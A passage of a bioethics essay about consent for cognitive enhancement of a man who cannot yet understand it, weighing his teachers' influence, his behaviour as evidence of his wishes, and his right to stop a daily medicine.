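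His teachers would influence his answer about further uplift. He would learn words such as "better" and "normal" from them, and if they were all uplifted and enthusiastic about it, he might come to see ordinary understanding as just a stage before something better. This is a much larger version of the kind of change that concerns Skowron. His sister could limit the influence by having him meet contented people with and without uplift, and by letting him live with his new abilities for some years before anyone offered him more. If he still wanted further uplift after that, it would be harder to attribute his answer to his teachers.

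The title of Law, Stergiopoulos and colleagues' *Get Well Enough to Make the Right Decision for Themselves* (2025) describes a similar aim for people with serious mental illness. But a woman who recovers from psychosis usually has earlier values to return to and can judge her treatment by them, whereas Tomas would be forming such values for the first time.

*Mind, machine, and the law*, a 2026 paper on disability rights, raises another objection. Devices that act on the brain may help people make decisions, but people must also keep the right to decide whether to use them. If Tomas could exercise that right only by giving informed consent, he could never receive the treatment that would enable him to give it. It would be more reasonable to let his behaviour count as far as it can. Fear that passed when his sister held his hand would be a reason to go slowly, but months of struggling would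 be a reason to stop.

Suppose that the treatment worked only while Tomas took a daily medicine, and that the speaking Tomas wanted to stop. He would have a capable adult's right to refuse it, though his doctors should ask him to wait a few weeks, because he could not change his mind once he lost his understanding. If he wanted to continue, he could leave instructions for his sister to give him the medicine whenever he lapsed. She would then have the kind of evidence of his wishes that Brother Fox left and Storar's mother never had. But the wordless Tomas might push the spoon away. She could reasonably hide the taste in jam, since he had asked her to give him the medicine, but if he was distressed every day, his instructions would not make that any easier for him to bear.
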